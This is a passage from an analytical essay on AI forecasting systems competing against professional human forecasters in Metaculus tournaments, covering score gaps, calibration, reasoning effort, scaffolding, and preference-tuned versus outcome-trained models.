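| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer figures, with a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the last row is an estimate from that p-value. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points is negligible, but the interval is wide enough that either side could be several points better. The change since spring was not significant either (p = 0.784), whereas the improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 was far too large to be noise.

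In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Hedging by the bots would produce this pattern. If the professionals give 95% to events with a 95% chance and the bots give 90%, the bots lose 5.4 points each time an event happens and gain 69 points each time one doesn't, for an average loss of 1.7 points. Overconfident professionals would also produce this pattern, and Metaculus's averages don't separate the two explanations.

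The best professionals still lead as individuals. They took nine of the top ten individual places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. Adding more bots to the bot team made it worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Combining models can cancel out errors, but not if most of the added models are much less accurate.

The Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems compete individually on about fifty questions, also shows rapid progress. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. On August 20, partway through the summer cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes these as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests, even though de Neufville works with Preseen and has an interest in presenting them more favorably.

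Luck matters a great deal in contests this short. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that only two of the ten best human forecasters in spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and that one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th by then.

### What rankings can show about training

Much of this progress comes from preference-tuned models. In Metaculus's spring survey, the ten highest-placed respondents who built their own bots all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts. Preference-tuned models can therefore help match professional forecasters. But nobody entered versions of the same models without preference tuning, which might have done better or worse.

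Recalibration makes the effect of tuning still harder to see. Methods such as Platt scaling keep forecasts in the same order, so they can improve calibration without changing discrimination. A well-calibrated system could therefore contain a poorly calibrated tuned model. Recalibration can't restore information lost to sycophancy, but the models in these tournaments don't interact with a user.

Differences between models aren't a good guide to training methods either. Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own, nearly all with the same prompt, and the best used GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort. It averaged 11.3 points against the others, compared with 4.6 for GPT-5.1 at its standard setting. That gap is larger than the one between first and twelfth place. More reasoning helped in all eight pairs Metaculus tested, so how long a model reasons can matter more than which company trained it.

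The software built around a model also affects its score. In the fall 2025 tournament, the five best systems beat a simple bot running on the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus equates this lead with about nine months of progress in general models. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

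In one Metaculus experiment, researchers optimized a prompt for GPT-4.1 so that its forecasts would stay close to the community prediction, a median of human forecasts on the site. The new prompt brought forecasts closer to the community prediction than the old one did, but in the live fall 2025 tournament it averaged 2.8 points per question, compared with 4.7 for the old prompt. Matching the consensus may therefore not be the same as forecasting well, but the experiment changed only a prompt, and outdated community predictions could also explain the result. A GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt came seventh among Metaculus's own bots the next spring, so the fall result may not hold in general.

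Comparisons between general models and outcome-trained ones come mostly from companies that sell forecasts or training data. According to the Metaculus synthesis, outcome training can bring small open models close to an earlier generation of commercial models, but most have not matched the best general models of their time. The exception is Mantic's version of gpt-oss-120b (see the section on resolved outcomes), which Mantic tested on past questions. Lightning Rod's outcome-trained Foresight-32B also reached first place in the sports section of Prophet Arena, a live benchmark.

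Neither result shows which kind of training works better in a complete system. Mantic's entry came fourth among the bots in spring 2026, but according to the synthesis, its tournament entries may not have used the outcome-trained model. Torchcast, whose three entries led ForecastBench's early results on data questions in July, combines models it trained itself with commercial ones. A fairer test would put a general model and an outcome-trained version of it into the same system, with the same searches and number of forecasts, and recalibrate both on earlier questions.

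Even then, the test would cover only questions that resolve. Many decisions depend on conditional forecasts, such as how a city's crime rate would change if it adopted a policy. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. If the city never adopts the policy, there is no outcome to score the forecast against, so developers who want to train on such questions need another signal, such as a judgment of the reasoning.
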